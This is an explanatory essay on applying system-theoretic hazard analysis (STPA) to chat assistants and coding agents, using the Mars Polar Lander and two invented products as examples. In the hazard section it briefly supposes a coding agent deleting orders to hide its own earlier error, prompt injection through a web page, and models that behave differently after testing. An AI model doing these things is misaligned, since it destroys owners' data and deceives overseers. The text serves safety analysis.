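# System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) applied to hazards in language model behaviour

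## Accidents in which no part fails, and how STPA analyses them

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, before any accident has happened, how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with John Thomas, and their *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains how to carry it out. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the aviation, defence and car industries use STPA widely. Researchers have recently begun to try it on products that contain a language model, the kind of program that writes a chat assistant's replies.

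STPA differs from earlier methods mainly in that it covers accidents in which every part of a system does what its makers specified and harm still results.

### Breaking a system into parts

Most of the tools that safety engineers use are 50 to 70 years old, and they involve dividing the system into parts, studying each part alone, and then combining the results. This works well for some properties, such as the weight of an aircraft, which is the sum of the weights of its parts.

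Failure modes and effects analysis applies the strategy from the bottom up. The analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and traces how the failure would affect the rest of the system. Fault tree analysis works from the top down, starting with an unwanted event, such as a burst tank, and tracing it through "and" and "or" branches to the failures that could cause it. With either method, the analyst can assign a probability to each failure and combine the probabilities.

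Suppose a tank bursts only if a relief valve sticks and a pressure alarm stays silent, and each happens once in a thousand occasions. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in a million, but that is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the same neglected maintenance round disables both, the true probability could be close to one in a thousand, about a thousand times the estimate, even though both inputs were right.

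Leveson and Thomas list four assumptions that have to hold before separate analyses add up to a correct picture of the whole:

1. Each component operates independently of the others, and each event is independent of all but its immediate neighbours in the chain.
2. A component behaves the same way when someone examines it alone as it does in its place in the system.
3. Components and events are free of feedback loops and other indirect interactions.
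4. An analyst can examine the interactions two at a time and combine them into a total.

These assumptions were true, or nearly so, for the electromechanical machines of the mid-twentieth century. Leveson and Thomas describe several cases where they were not. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had valves to carry battery smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the two failures were not independent. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as intended in a car park, but on a moving ferry it disabled every rental car aboard, and the ferry system came to a standstill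 until enough tow trucks arrived.

A failure probability makes sense for something that fails at random, as a relay does when it wears out, but software doesn't wear out. Leveson argues that, apart from rare hardware faults, software contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, in circumstances where that turns out to be unsafe. She traces most such losses to errors in the requirements, for which there are no failure rates.

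### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and sent no further signals. A parachute was meant to slow the craft before descent engines took over near the ground. Software controlled the engines and had to switch them off as soon as the craft touched down. Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, reconstructed what probably happened next. When the legs unfolded, with the craft still hanging from its parachute, the jolt produced brief false signals in the sensors. The software registered a touchdown if a signal lasted for two consecutive readings, as most of the false ones did in tests, and stored the result. About 40 metres above the surface, the software began checking for touchdown, read the stored indication and cut the engines. According to JPL's *Report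 on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the craft was then descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, compared with a planned touchdown speed of 2.4.

All of this is inferred, because no flight record exists. To save money, the project had decided not to send data home during the descent. The investigators still had "little doubt" about the cause, partly because their tests showed that at least one false touchdown signal was almost certain.

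In Leveson and Thomas's account, no part of the Mars Polar Lander failed. The engines carried out the command they received. The sensors produced noise that engineers expected. In a later part of JPL's investigation report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the reviewers who examined the electronics judged the sensor well suited to its job, though they noted that its circuit lacked electrical filtering. The software ran as written, but its requirements did not mention the noise, perhaps because nobody meant the program to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor.

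In JPL's account, the investigators wrote that the software was supposed to ignore early touchdown signals and "was not properly implemented", which sounds like a broken part. This is compatible with saying that no part failed, because the program complied with the engineers' written requirements even though it did not do what they wanted. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), a short entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, supports the view that the program complied, since it reports that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for anyone to verify that the program was immune to these signals.

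The lander is an awkward example to use against fault trees, because a fault tree had identified the problem. After NASA lost the lander's companion craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL engineers drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, satisfied them by describing how it had designed and tested the software. Leveson and Thomas write that decomposition "cannot identify" causes of this kind, which is too strong for their own example. The tree included the event but didn't lead anyone to the mechanism, which lay in how the program treated a signal that arrived before the program needed it. Nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration. A probability on that branch would not have helped much either, because early shutdown was close to guaranteed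 given how the code and the legs worked.

### Safety as a control problem

In 2004 Leveson, who had by then worked on software safety for years, published a different model of how accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). According to Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of her 2004 paper of the same name, one of her objections to chains of events is that they are subjective, because investigators have to stop tracing back somewhere and tend to stop where it is convenient. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes the model in full.

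In STAMP, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it appears only when parts interact. For example, whether an aircraft is at a safe distance depends on where the other aircraft are. If each airline chose its own routes and times, many of them might try to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control constrains the whole system by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart, even when this slows some flights.

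In STAMP, every accident happens because the parts of a system interacted in a way that violated a constraint the system had to satisfy, and the controls meant to enforce that constraint were missing or too weak. Safety is therefore a control problem, and risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints. Conventional practice instead calculates risk by multiplying the likelihood of a failure by its severity.

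In STAMP, "control" includes an interlock that stops a machine from starting with its door open, but also maintenance procedures, insurance, the courts and workplace habits. The model covers component failures too, since a stuck valve can violate a constraint on pressure. Leveson and Thomas therefore treat the older chain-of-failures model as a subset of theirs. The definition of control is so broad that it's hard to think of an accident that couldn't be described as inadequate control, which makes STAMP difficult to test as a theory of why accidents happen. It is better understood as a choice about where to look for causes, to be judged by what people find there.

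### Once round the control loop

Analysts using STPA examine a diagram built from repeated feedback control loops. The Mars lander's descent software is a convenient example.

The software is the *controller*. A controller is a person, organisation or program that issues commands to something and chooses them based partly on the information that comes back. The method it uses to choose is its *control algorithm*. For the lander, the relevant rule was roughly to stop the engines if the craft was below 40 metres and had landed. To apply this rule, the program needs a record of whether the craft has landed. That record is part of its *process model*, which is what the controller treats as true about the thing it controls. A program's process model may be just a few stored values, while a person's is what engineers call a mental model.

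The command to stop the engines is a *control action* on the *controlled process*, here the engines and the descending craft. The controller receives signals from the legs as *feedback* and uses them to update its process model, which completes the control loop.

The error was in the process model, which registered a landing that had not happened because the legs unfolding could produce the same feedback as touchdown. The control algorithm was correct, since the engines should stop once the craft has landed, and the engines responded correctly to the command. In other accidents, the algorithm may be wrong, feedback may arrive late or not at all, or something may prevent a good command from taking effect.

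Missing feedback can be hard to recognise from its symptoms. Leveson and Thomas report a case from the University of Graz in which a flight simulator's rudder pedals kept breaking, although they were the same pedals used in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software didn't reproduce the dip, so pilots kept pressing the pedals, longer and harder than they needed to. The remedy was to change the software rather than blame or retrain the pilots or buy stronger pedals, and inspecting the pedals would not have suggested it.

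Real systems contain many such loops, stacked on top of each other. Leveson analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, where operators restarting a reactor kept adding heat when it was already too hot. Their error is understandable given the information they had. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they believed, as the plant's designers did, that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. This had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test. The operators' managers had let inexperienced staff write the start-up instructions, and inspections by the regulators above them mostly confirmed that the right documents existed. Managers and regulators are controllers too, with process models that can become outdated and feedback that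 can mislead them. STPA calls a diagram of all these loops, with authority running from top to bottom, a *control structure*.

### The four steps of STPA, and how CAST differs

STPA turns this picture into a procedure with four steps.

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** Name the losses that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to those losses under worst-case conditions.
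2. **Model the control structure.** Draw the controllers, the control actions, the feedback and the processes under control, coarsely at first and in more detail later.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action, find the contexts in which giving it, or withholding it, would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Explain what could make a controller act unsafely, or what could stop a safe command from being carried out.

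For the lander, the loss is mission failure and the hazard is that the craft hits the ground faster than its legs can bear. The third step produces an entry such as "the descent software stops the engines while the craft is still above the surface". Analysts can write this entry without failure data and without assuming that anything is broken. In the fourth step, they look for ways the program could register a landing too early, which leads them to the leg sensors and anything that might disturb them during the descent. This analysis is easy to reconstruct when the cause is already known. Leveson and Thomas also make the empirical claim that STPA finds more causes than the older methods when analysts don't know the answer.

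CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is STPA's counterpart for analysing accidents that have already happened. It is also based on STAMP and uses the same kind of control structure. The analyst asks what each controller was responsible for, what information it had, and why its actions made sense in its situation. CAST traces the causes of one accident as far up the hierarchy as they go, whereas STPA has to cover everything that could go wrong. Leveson used CAST to analyse the Moerdijk accident. She objects that most ordinary accident reports would label the operators' actions as human failure and stop there.

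### The parts of a language model product

A chat assistant consists of parts that different people made at different times.

A language model assistant starts as a *base model*, which its developer trains on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. A base model can continue almost any kind of writing, but it has no settled habit of being helpful. It may well respond to a question with more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. *Further training* turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on sample conversations, on judgements of which replies are better, and on tasks whose results a program can check. This adjusts the same numbers that the original training produced, so there is no separate "assistant module" that an engineer could take out and test.

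The business that builds a product on the model, usually called the operator, writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. Ordinary software called the *scaffold* assembles the model's input and handles its output. Some products give the model *tools*, such as a web search or a payment system. The model requests a tool by writing a call in a set format, and the scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input. To provide *memory*, the scaffold usually saves notes from earlier sessions and inserts them into later ones, because the model itself does not change between conversations. When the scaffold lets the model take many steps in a row without asking the user, people call the product an *agent*.

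In a hypothetical example, a travel company's assistant can change and cancel bookings. In spring, a customer moving a hotel stay by one night gets tired of the confirmation questions and tells the assistant to stop asking and make the change. The memory feature saves a note that she prefers changes without confirmation. In autumn, she writes that her flights to Lisbon clash with a wedding and asks the assistant to sort it out. The system prompt tells the assistant to settle problems within a single conversation. She wants a later flight, but the model calls the cancellation tool, and she loses a non-refundable fare.

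The tool carried out a valid request on the right account, the memory returned the note exactly as saved, the scaffold delivered everything it should have, and the company's instruction was sensible. The only part left is the model. Its developer will have trained it both to check before taking irreversible steps and to respect users' stated preferences, and in this conversation those two aims conflict. Many people would say the model should have asked, and perhaps it should have, but very likely no document specifies which aim takes priority. The Mars lander's software could at least be compared with written requirements. Most of what a language model writes has no such definite standard, so saying that the model failed often means only that somebody disliked the result.

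The four assumptions of decomposition also hold poorly here. A model does not behave the same way in isolation as it does in a deployed system, because the system prompt, the saved notes and the tool results are all part of its input, and changing any of them can change the reply. The model is also subject to feedback, since each reply becomes part of the input for the next one and the user reacts to it. An analyst also cannot study the interactions only in pairs, because the saved note was harmless without the cancellation tool, and the two together might have been harmless under a system prompt that put less emphasis on speed.

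Language models arguably suit the probabilistic approach better than ordinary software does, because products usually pick each word partly at random. The same input can therefore produce different replies, and anyone can run a test a thousand times and count the bad ones. Such counts are useful, but they describe the model only on the inputs that the testers chose. They will not carry over to a travel company's customers if those customers' conversations contain notes, tools and instructions that the test did not.

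Sometimes a part does fail. Tools crash, and a scaffold may cut off the end of a long document without warning. An engineer can then find the faulty part and repair it. But in the Lisbon case, blaming the model suggests one remedy, more training, and draws attention away from cheaper ones. The company could have the cancellation tool return the fare rules before it acts, or have the memory record that the customer was talking about a hotel.

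## Naming losses and hazards without reference to intent

Nobody would dispute that the customer in the Lisbon case lost a fare she had paid for, but people could argue for a long time about whether the model, the saved note or the system prompt was to blame. STPA first identifies what must not be lost and leaves the causes until later.

### From values to losses

A loss involves something a stakeholder values, such as a life, money, a reputation or a secret. Leveson and Thomas suggest finding losses by listing the stakeholders, asking each what they value or want to achieve, and restating each answer as a loss. For example, a company's goal of generating electricity becomes "loss of power generation". The stakeholders can then rank the losses. Every later finding traces back to at least one loss, so the ranking also gives an order for dealing with the findings.

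A loss should not mention a component or a cause. "Loss of savings through bad model output" breaks this rule because it excludes in advance every other way the product could cost someone their savings. Analysts should also write down any loss they decide to leave out.

Two invented products will serve as examples from here on.

Example A is a chat assistant with a memory. One user has talked to it most evenings for six weeks, at first about his job and then about a rule he has devised for trading currencies. The assistant has encouraged him, and its memory contains a false note that the rule works. He now plans to put his savings into trades based on the rule.

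Example B is a coding agent at an online furniture retailer. An engineer gives it tasks in plain English, and it writes programs, runs them and reads the results. It has access to the company's database, which holds every order and the customers' names and addresses. The engineer has asked it to delete some old test records.

Three losses cover both examples:

- L-1: Injury or death.
- L-2: Loss of money, property or data.
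- L-3: Exposure of private information.

The list leaves out the companies' reputations and revenue, which their managers would probably want to add.

### Drawing the boundary

The analyst decides what to treat as the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. In their example, people may die if a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material near a city while the wind is blowing towards it. Engineers can control the release, but they can't control the wind and may not control the city's location. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind and the city are part of the environment.

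In example A, the boundary includes the model, the system prompt, the memory, the scaffold and the people who can change them. The user's savings lie outside, as does any friend who might talk him out of it. In example B, the boundary includes the agent, its permissions, the database, the backups and the engineers who assign the work. The environment includes what a stranger does with a customer's address after obtaining it.

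The system boundary depends on who does the analysis. A business that rents its model from a developer can rewrite the system prompt but usually has little say over training, so it can change fewer parts of the system than the developer can. Even developers have limited control over what a model learns. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) met this difficulty in *From Silos to Systems* when they applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and programs that generate images from text. The people they consulted could see little of what the models had learned and control less. A boundary drawn tightly around the model was therefore not much use, so Rismani and her colleagues drew each boundary around the work of building and using the system.

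"Use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for the image generators because people could use them for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard, where people control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. A chat assistant's uses are also open-ended, so example A is limited to one user and one long conversation.

### The form of a hazard

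Leveson and Thomas write each hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and, in square brackets, a link to losses. One of their aviation hazards is "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight", followed by the numbers of the four losses it could cause.

They set three criteria:

1. A hazard is a state or condition of the system as a whole. A leaking hydraulic line is a component-level cause, and a storm is part of the environment.
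2. Some worst-case environment exists in which the hazard leads to a loss. The loss need not follow every time, since the wind may carry a toxic cloud away from the nearest town.
3. A hazard is a state that people want to prevent. An aircraft in flight can crash, but nobody would build aircraft if flight itself were a state to avoid.

The third criterion excludes some entries that might seem like hazards for language models. "The agent can write to the database" describes a state that could lead to a loss, but the company in example B gave the agent that access to do its job. "The user trusts the assistant" is excluded for the same reason.

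Three hazards will run through both examples:

- H-1: The system sustains a false belief on which a user is about to act [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The system alters or deletes data that its owner has not released for change [L-2].
- H-3: The system gives private data to someone not entitled to it [L-3].

An assistant sustains a belief if it introduces, confirms or builds on it, so it doesn't matter whether the user or the assistant thought of the trading rule. In this user's case, H-1 leads to L-2. It would lead to L-1 if the belief were that he could safely stop taking his heart medication. In example B, the company owns the data. It released the test records when its engineer assigned the task, but it has not released the customers' orders.

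The words "on which a user is about to act" keep H-1 from covering every small mistake about the release date of a film. They limit the hazard just as "in flight" limits the aircraft hazard to situations where a short distance between two aircraft matters. They are open to objection, because the user's plans lie outside the system boundary and the definition of a hazard already assumes a worst-case environment. They also mean that if the user never mentions his plans, the system can be in the hazardous state without any part of it detecting this.

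Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and splitting them later if the analysis needs more detail. To split a hazard, the analyst asks what must be controlled to prevent it. To stop an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground, someone must control its braking, acceleration and steering, and each of these leads to more specific hazards. For H-2, two obvious things to control are which data the agent changes and when it changes them. The first gives "the system changes live orders when the owner has released only test records". The second gives "the system changes released records after the release has ended", which might happen if the agent returned to an unfinished task a week later, when the engineers had started using the records again.

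### Why "unintended" does not belong in a hazard

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to describe hazards with words such as "unsafe", "unintended" or "accidental". The hazards are supposed to define what "unsafe" means for the system, so "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular. Analysts who began with hazards like that have struggled in the later steps and missed important cases.

Besides making hazards clearer, the ban means that a hazard doesn't depend on anything having malfunctioned. Leveson and Thomas give the example of "controlled flight of aircraft into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. A search for technical failures might omit it. They argue that analysts can't assume the specified functions are safe, so a hazard should not be defined as a deviation from the specification. This rule can be hard to follow. For example, in their analysis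 of the infection warning system, Rismani and colleagues list as a hazard that a model or output does not meet performance requirements. If the requirements are wrong, as they were for the Mars lander, the system can meet them all and still miss a sick baby.

The other consequence is that a hazard doesn't depend on motive. Suppose someone had written H-2 as "the system accidentally deletes customer data". Consider four ways in which the coding agent in example B might delete live orders:

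- A fault in the scaffold sends its command to the wrong table.
- The agent takes "old test records" to include real orders from a trial period.
- A web page that it consults contains hidden instructions from an attacker.
- The agent deletes the orders to conceal that a program it wrote earlier had corrupted them.

The fourth deletion was not an accident, and arguably neither was the third, because the attacker intended it. Both would be left out of the analysis. H-2 as worded above covers all four deletions, and anyone with the database's log and a list of the released records can check whether it has occurred. They don't need to know what the model was trying to do, although that may still help explain the deletion or predict the next one.

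H-2 does depend on the owner's wishes. Some reference to wishes is hard to avoid when the system is sometimes supposed to do the dangerous thing. Leveson and Thomas break their own rule in such a case, since their introduction gives "accidental detonation of weapons must be prevented" as an example of a constraint. The constraint needs some qualification, because a weapon that could never detonate would be useless, but prohibiting "detonation without an authorised command" would provide it and also cover sabotage. Permission works better than intent because people can record it in advance and look it up afterwards.

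### Repairing "the model is deceptive"

People who worry about language models often propose hazards like "the model is deceptive". This describes a disposition of one component, which can exist for years without the system being in a dangerous state. It also has no link to a loss, since a model that bluffs well in a card game is deceptive without harming anyone.

To repair a hazard described in terms of intent, the analyst asks what loss the person who proposed it fears, which may be that users will be misled and lose money. The analyst then identifies the state the system would be in just before that happened. A user would hold a false belief, the product would be supporting it, and the user would be about to act on it. This state is H-1, which is linked to L-2.

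The repaired version covers more cases than the original. In example A, the assistant may never have written anything that anyone would call a lie. It may have praised the trading rule in the first week because of a few lucky trades, and the note "the rule works" may then have been carried from memory into every later conversation. The user's savings are in as much danger as if the model had intended to cheat him.

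The person might instead have feared that a model would behave well in its developer's tests and badly after release. H-1 does not capture this, because the person with the false belief is now the developer. This fear needs its own hazard, perhaps "the developer releases a model whose behaviour in use differs from what its tests indicated", and a system boundary that includes the testing. The word "deceptive" covered two problems with different remedies. The analyst can use it again in the fourth step to describe one possible cause of either hazard.

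### Turning hazards into constraints

A safety constraint restates a hazard as a condition to enforce and is linked to that hazard. Leveson and Thomas add a further kind of constraint, which requires somebody or something to detect the hazard if it still occurs and limit the loss. The constraints for the two examples are as follows.

| Constraint | If the hazard occurs anyway |
|---|---|
| SC-1: The system must not sustain a false belief on which a user is about to act [H-1]. | The system must detect this, and the user must learn of the error in time to change his mind. |
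| SC-2: The system must not alter or delete data that its owner has not released for change [H-2]. | The owner must find out, and must be able to restore the data before the loss becomes permanent. |
| SC-3: The system must not give private data to anyone not entitled to it [H-3]. | The disclosure must stop, and the people whose data it was must learn of it. |

None of these constraints specifies a solution. Leveson and Thomas warn that choosing one this early can hide better ones. For example, if SC-2 required the agent to ask an engineer before every deletion, analysts might overlook the option of working on a copy of the database, which might protect the data just as well and interrupt the engineers less. SC-1 is the hardest of the three to enforce, because something in the system must be able to tell which beliefs are false.

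In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent working inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. For each of eight hazards, they set one constraint to prevent it, one to return the system to safety, and one to repair the damage. For example, if the agent has more permissions than its task requires, the system must revoke the excess before the agent uses it. If the agent has already used it and caused losses, the system must also undo the changes and remove any accounts the agent created.

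Although the analysis concerns loss of control over AI, none of its eight hazards mentions deception or hidden goals. But several are hard to distinguish from causes. For example, "AI-generated outputs are integrated without effective independent verification" describes a missing safeguard, and the harm comes from whatever the unverified code does. Five of the hazards each link to at least five of the six listed losses, so the links do little to show what each hazard puts at risk. Hazards like H-2, which describe what happens to the data, are more specific, though they would not suit a company worried about gradually losing control of its infrastructure.

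### Whether AI products need new hazards

A careless clerk could cause H-2 or H-3, as could a coding agent, and a bad financial adviser could cause H-1. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), a study from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that this is typical. Walsh and Schulker coded 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm and near-harm involving AI, and found that 7 losses and 14 hazards covered all of them.

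The most common losses were injury or death and property damage. Most came from AI systems that move, and some from medical software. The usual hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance, much as in the aviation example. Losses of freedom and of income or benefits were also common, mainly from software that supports decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The typical hazards there were imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit. Walsh and Schulker conclude that these losses and hazards also occur in other systems, though the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the solutions may be specific to AI.

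In one of Walsh and Schulker's cases, a health system used a machine learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care, and automatically enrolled those with the top 3 per cent of risk scores. The developers had trained the model to predict future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups of patients use fewer services than they need, so the model underestimated how ill they were, and Black patients in the programme were sicker than white patients with the same score. Walsh and Schulker stated the hazard plainly as "System did not enroll high-risk patients in care management program". They did not have to decide whether the model, which may have predicted costs well, was biased or had malfunctioned.

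The study supports the claim about AI in general better than any claim about chat assistants. Walsh and Schulker concentrated on incidents in which a specific person or organisation suffered or nearly suffered tangible harm, so their method favoured familiar kinds of loss. The AI Incident Database gives as typical entries an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that crashes a market and a face recognition error that leads to an arrest. None of these resembles a conversation that goes on for weeks. The hazards that the SEI researchers identify as common involve distances, sanctions and benefits, not what a person has come to believe.

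### Hazards mixed with their causes

Writing hazards from scratch is slow even for experts, which is partly why Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) offered a ready-made set in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and presented the set through the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC). It applies to products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the scaffold searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. They applied STPA to hazards from the generative AI literature and arrived at six "critical hazard scenarios".

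The table sets each scenario beside a hazard that would meet the Handbook's rules.

| Scenario | What it describes | A hazard it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | A cause, including a motive | The system gives instructions for entering a computer network to someone with no authority over it |
| A user engages in unauthorised use | A cause: one person's conduct | A decision that the law reserves for a human takes effect without a human having made it |
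| The product generates unacceptable content in response to a benign prompt | A hazard whose condition is still blank, plus a circumstance | H-3, if the content is private data |
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | Failure to detect a hazard | H-1 |
| The user is unable to correct output of unacceptable quality | Failure to recover from a hazard | H-1, if someone goes on to use the output |
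| The user is over- or under-reliant on the system | A cause: a faulty mental model | H-1, in the case of over-reliance |

None of the six, as written, meets the Handbook's definition of a hazard. The third comes closest because it describes something the product does, but "unacceptable" is as circular as "unsafe". The fourth and fifth correspond to the right-hand column of the constraints table because they describe what happens when nobody notices or repairs a hazardous state.

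The mixture matters most in the first scenario. If the hazard requires a malicious user, the analysis will leave out a student who asks for the same instructions out of curiosity and then posts them where a burglar can read them. The mixture matters less for planning tests, which is what Charnetzki and Pomales had in mind. Each scenario includes questions for the product's managers and suggestions for tests. In a worked example about business intelligence, they rated undetected poor output as high in both technical risk and impact. An analyst following the Handbook could use most of the scenarios as prompts for the fourth step.

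### When people disagree about what counts as harm

Aircraft engineers agree that a crash is a loss, but Rismani and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as a harm from AI, and that the answer often depends on context. The losses they list include some that are unlikely to appear in an aviation report, such as loss of creativity and loss of diversity for artists who make storyboards with image generators. To find such losses, they recommend consulting published lists of harms, the relevant industry's rules, and research done with affected communities.

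In STPA, a loss is whatever a named stakeholder is not willing to accept, so the analyst doesn't need a general theory of harm. People may disagree about whether constant praise from a chat assistant harms someone. If the user's sister objects to it, the analyst can list the loss she fears and put her name beside it. If the operator refuses to include that loss, the analyst can record the refusal too. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different sets of hazards from the same sources, and think the method should expose such judgements to inspection rather than remove them.

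The reply does not settle who counts as a stakeholder. Carlucci and colleagues took the viewpoint of the AI company's developers and executives, and their six losses include intellectual property, reputation and revenue but not injury or death. They treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, and argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. This sensibly keeps the work manageable, but it also means that no constraint traces directly to a bystander's injury. In example B, probably nobody will consult the customers whose addresses are in the database, although they have the most at stake in L-3.

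Stakeholders also want incompatible things. The user in example A may enjoy having his trading rule praised, his family wants the savings left alone, and the operator wants him to renew his subscription. Ranking the losses would prioritize these interests, but the method has no rule for deciding whose ranking to use.

H-1 is also difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which beliefs are false. The link to losses helps by excluding most arguments about religion or politics that end without anyone losing money or getting hurt. It doesn't help with a disputed diagnosis or a speculative investment, where experts may disagree and a wrong decision could be ruinous.

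Some users would say that being lied to is itself a loss, even if it does them no other harm. The definition of a loss allows this, but L-1 to L-3 don't include it, so an analysis based on them would not identify an otherwise harmless lie as a problem. An operator that promises its users honesty would have reason to add being lied to as a fourth loss, and its analysts would then need a way to tell lies from mistakes.

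## What counts as a controller in a chat assistant or agent

SC-2 requires that the furniture retailer's system delete only data that its owner has released, but it does not specify who should ensure this. The analyst determines that in the second step of STPA by drawing the control structure.

### Rules for the diagram

A control structure is a functional diagram whose arrows show the commands and information that can pass between the boxes, regardless of the cables or radio links that carry them. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, a command to a remotely piloted aircraft travels through a console, a network switch, a transmitter and a satellite, but the first version of the diagram shows this path as a single arrow. An analyst of a chat assistant can likewise leave out the data centre where the model runs.

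A controller's height on the page represents its authority. Downward arrows are commands, upward arrows are feedback, and horizontal arrows carry other information between controllers at the same level. Most boxes in the middle are both controllers and controlled processes, such as an aircraft's automation, which commands the brakes and takes commands from the crew. The boxes need not form a single chain, because two controllers can share a process, and a high-level controller can sometimes bypass the one below it, as pilots do when they brake manually.

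Leveson and Thomas derive the contents of the diagram from the safety constraints. They divide each constraint into responsibilities and assign these to controllers. They then work out which commands each controller needs, what information it needs to choose between them, and what feedback would supply that information. For example, an aircraft's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs feedback such as wheel speeds to detect skidding.

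For SC-2, the coding agent's responsibility is to delete only the records that the engineer has released. The engineer therefore has to give it a list of those records, or a rule that it can check against the database. The phrase "old test records" is neither. The analyst finds this gap before looking for unsafe commands.

The label on a box should name a role. "Flight crew" is correct whether the crew sits in the cockpit or on the ground, and "autobrake controller" is better than "single board computer". In example B, the label "approver of deletions" would still be correct if the retailer replaced the human approver with a second language model, although the likely mistakes would change.

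An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command. The analyst does not assume that the controller will send it when needed, or that the recipient will obey. This suits language models, which do not follow their system prompts reliably. An operator's instruction to avoid investment advice goes into the diagram even if the model sometimes ignores it, and later steps examine what happens when it does. Leveson and Thomas point out that disobedience can also prevent a loss, as when a pilot keeps a flight safe by refusing an instruction from air traffic control.

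Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw. A controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose safe commands, or feedback may go to someone who cannot act on it.

### A test for controllers

A controller makes decisions to achieve a goal, and it usually also supervises what is below it and has authority over it. Influence alone doesn't make something a controller, since almost everything in a chat product influences almost everything else. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a high temperature reading that causes a controller to switch on a fan. The reading is feedback, even though it triggers a response. Similarly, air traffic control has to respond when a pilot declares an emergency, but the pilot has no authority over air traffic control.

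Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out four conditions that make this easier to apply:

1. **Goal:** the controller has objectives to meet and safety constraints to enforce.
2. **Action:** it can affect the state of the process.
3. **Observability:** it can find out what that state is.
4. **Model:** it is or contains a model of the process. A person who controls something with the help of AI also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

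An analyst can apply the goal condition to a language model without deciding whether the model wants anything. An autobrake's goal is to slow the aircraft because engineers gave it that job, and the analyst can treat a model's assigned task as its goal in the same way. It is harder to decide what else belongs inside the box marked "model".

Dobbe also uses the conditions to show what a poor controller lacks, taking the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as his example. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into heavy debt and had to sell their homes or cars. In his analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs to influence decisions, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards.

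Dobbe uses the case to argue that nobody can make AI safe by working on the model alone. He also gives the example of software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust its outputs until they meet some definition of fairness, but police who already concentrate on certain neighbourhoods will still make more arrests there. The developers may then train the next version on those arrests. The bias comes from a loop that runs through the police and their records, so correcting the model does not remove it. Dobbe also doesn't think training can replace outside safeguards, because it can make a dangerous output less likely but cannot rule it out.

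*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) restates the argument more sharply in reply to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. Dobbe objects that the survey concentrates on technical remedies, and that the wider debate confuses safety with the reliability of models. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Part of his reasoning appears in his earlier chapter, where he argues that physical limits restrain the designers of machines, but software designers can keep adding functions until nobody can specify what the program should or should not do. He regards language models as a prime example.

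The argument about context is a strong reason to draw more than one box, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion about general-purpose AI. A travel company that builds an assistant on a general-purpose model narrows the model's use, and can then write requirements for that use. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) likewise apply STPA only to agents with one specific task, because they find it difficult to state precise safety requirements for anything broader. Dobbe's objection applies more strongly to example A, where the user can talk about anything.

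### Seven candidates

The table applies these ideas to the parts of a language model product and the people around it.

| Candidate | Commands | Feedback | What it could have wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
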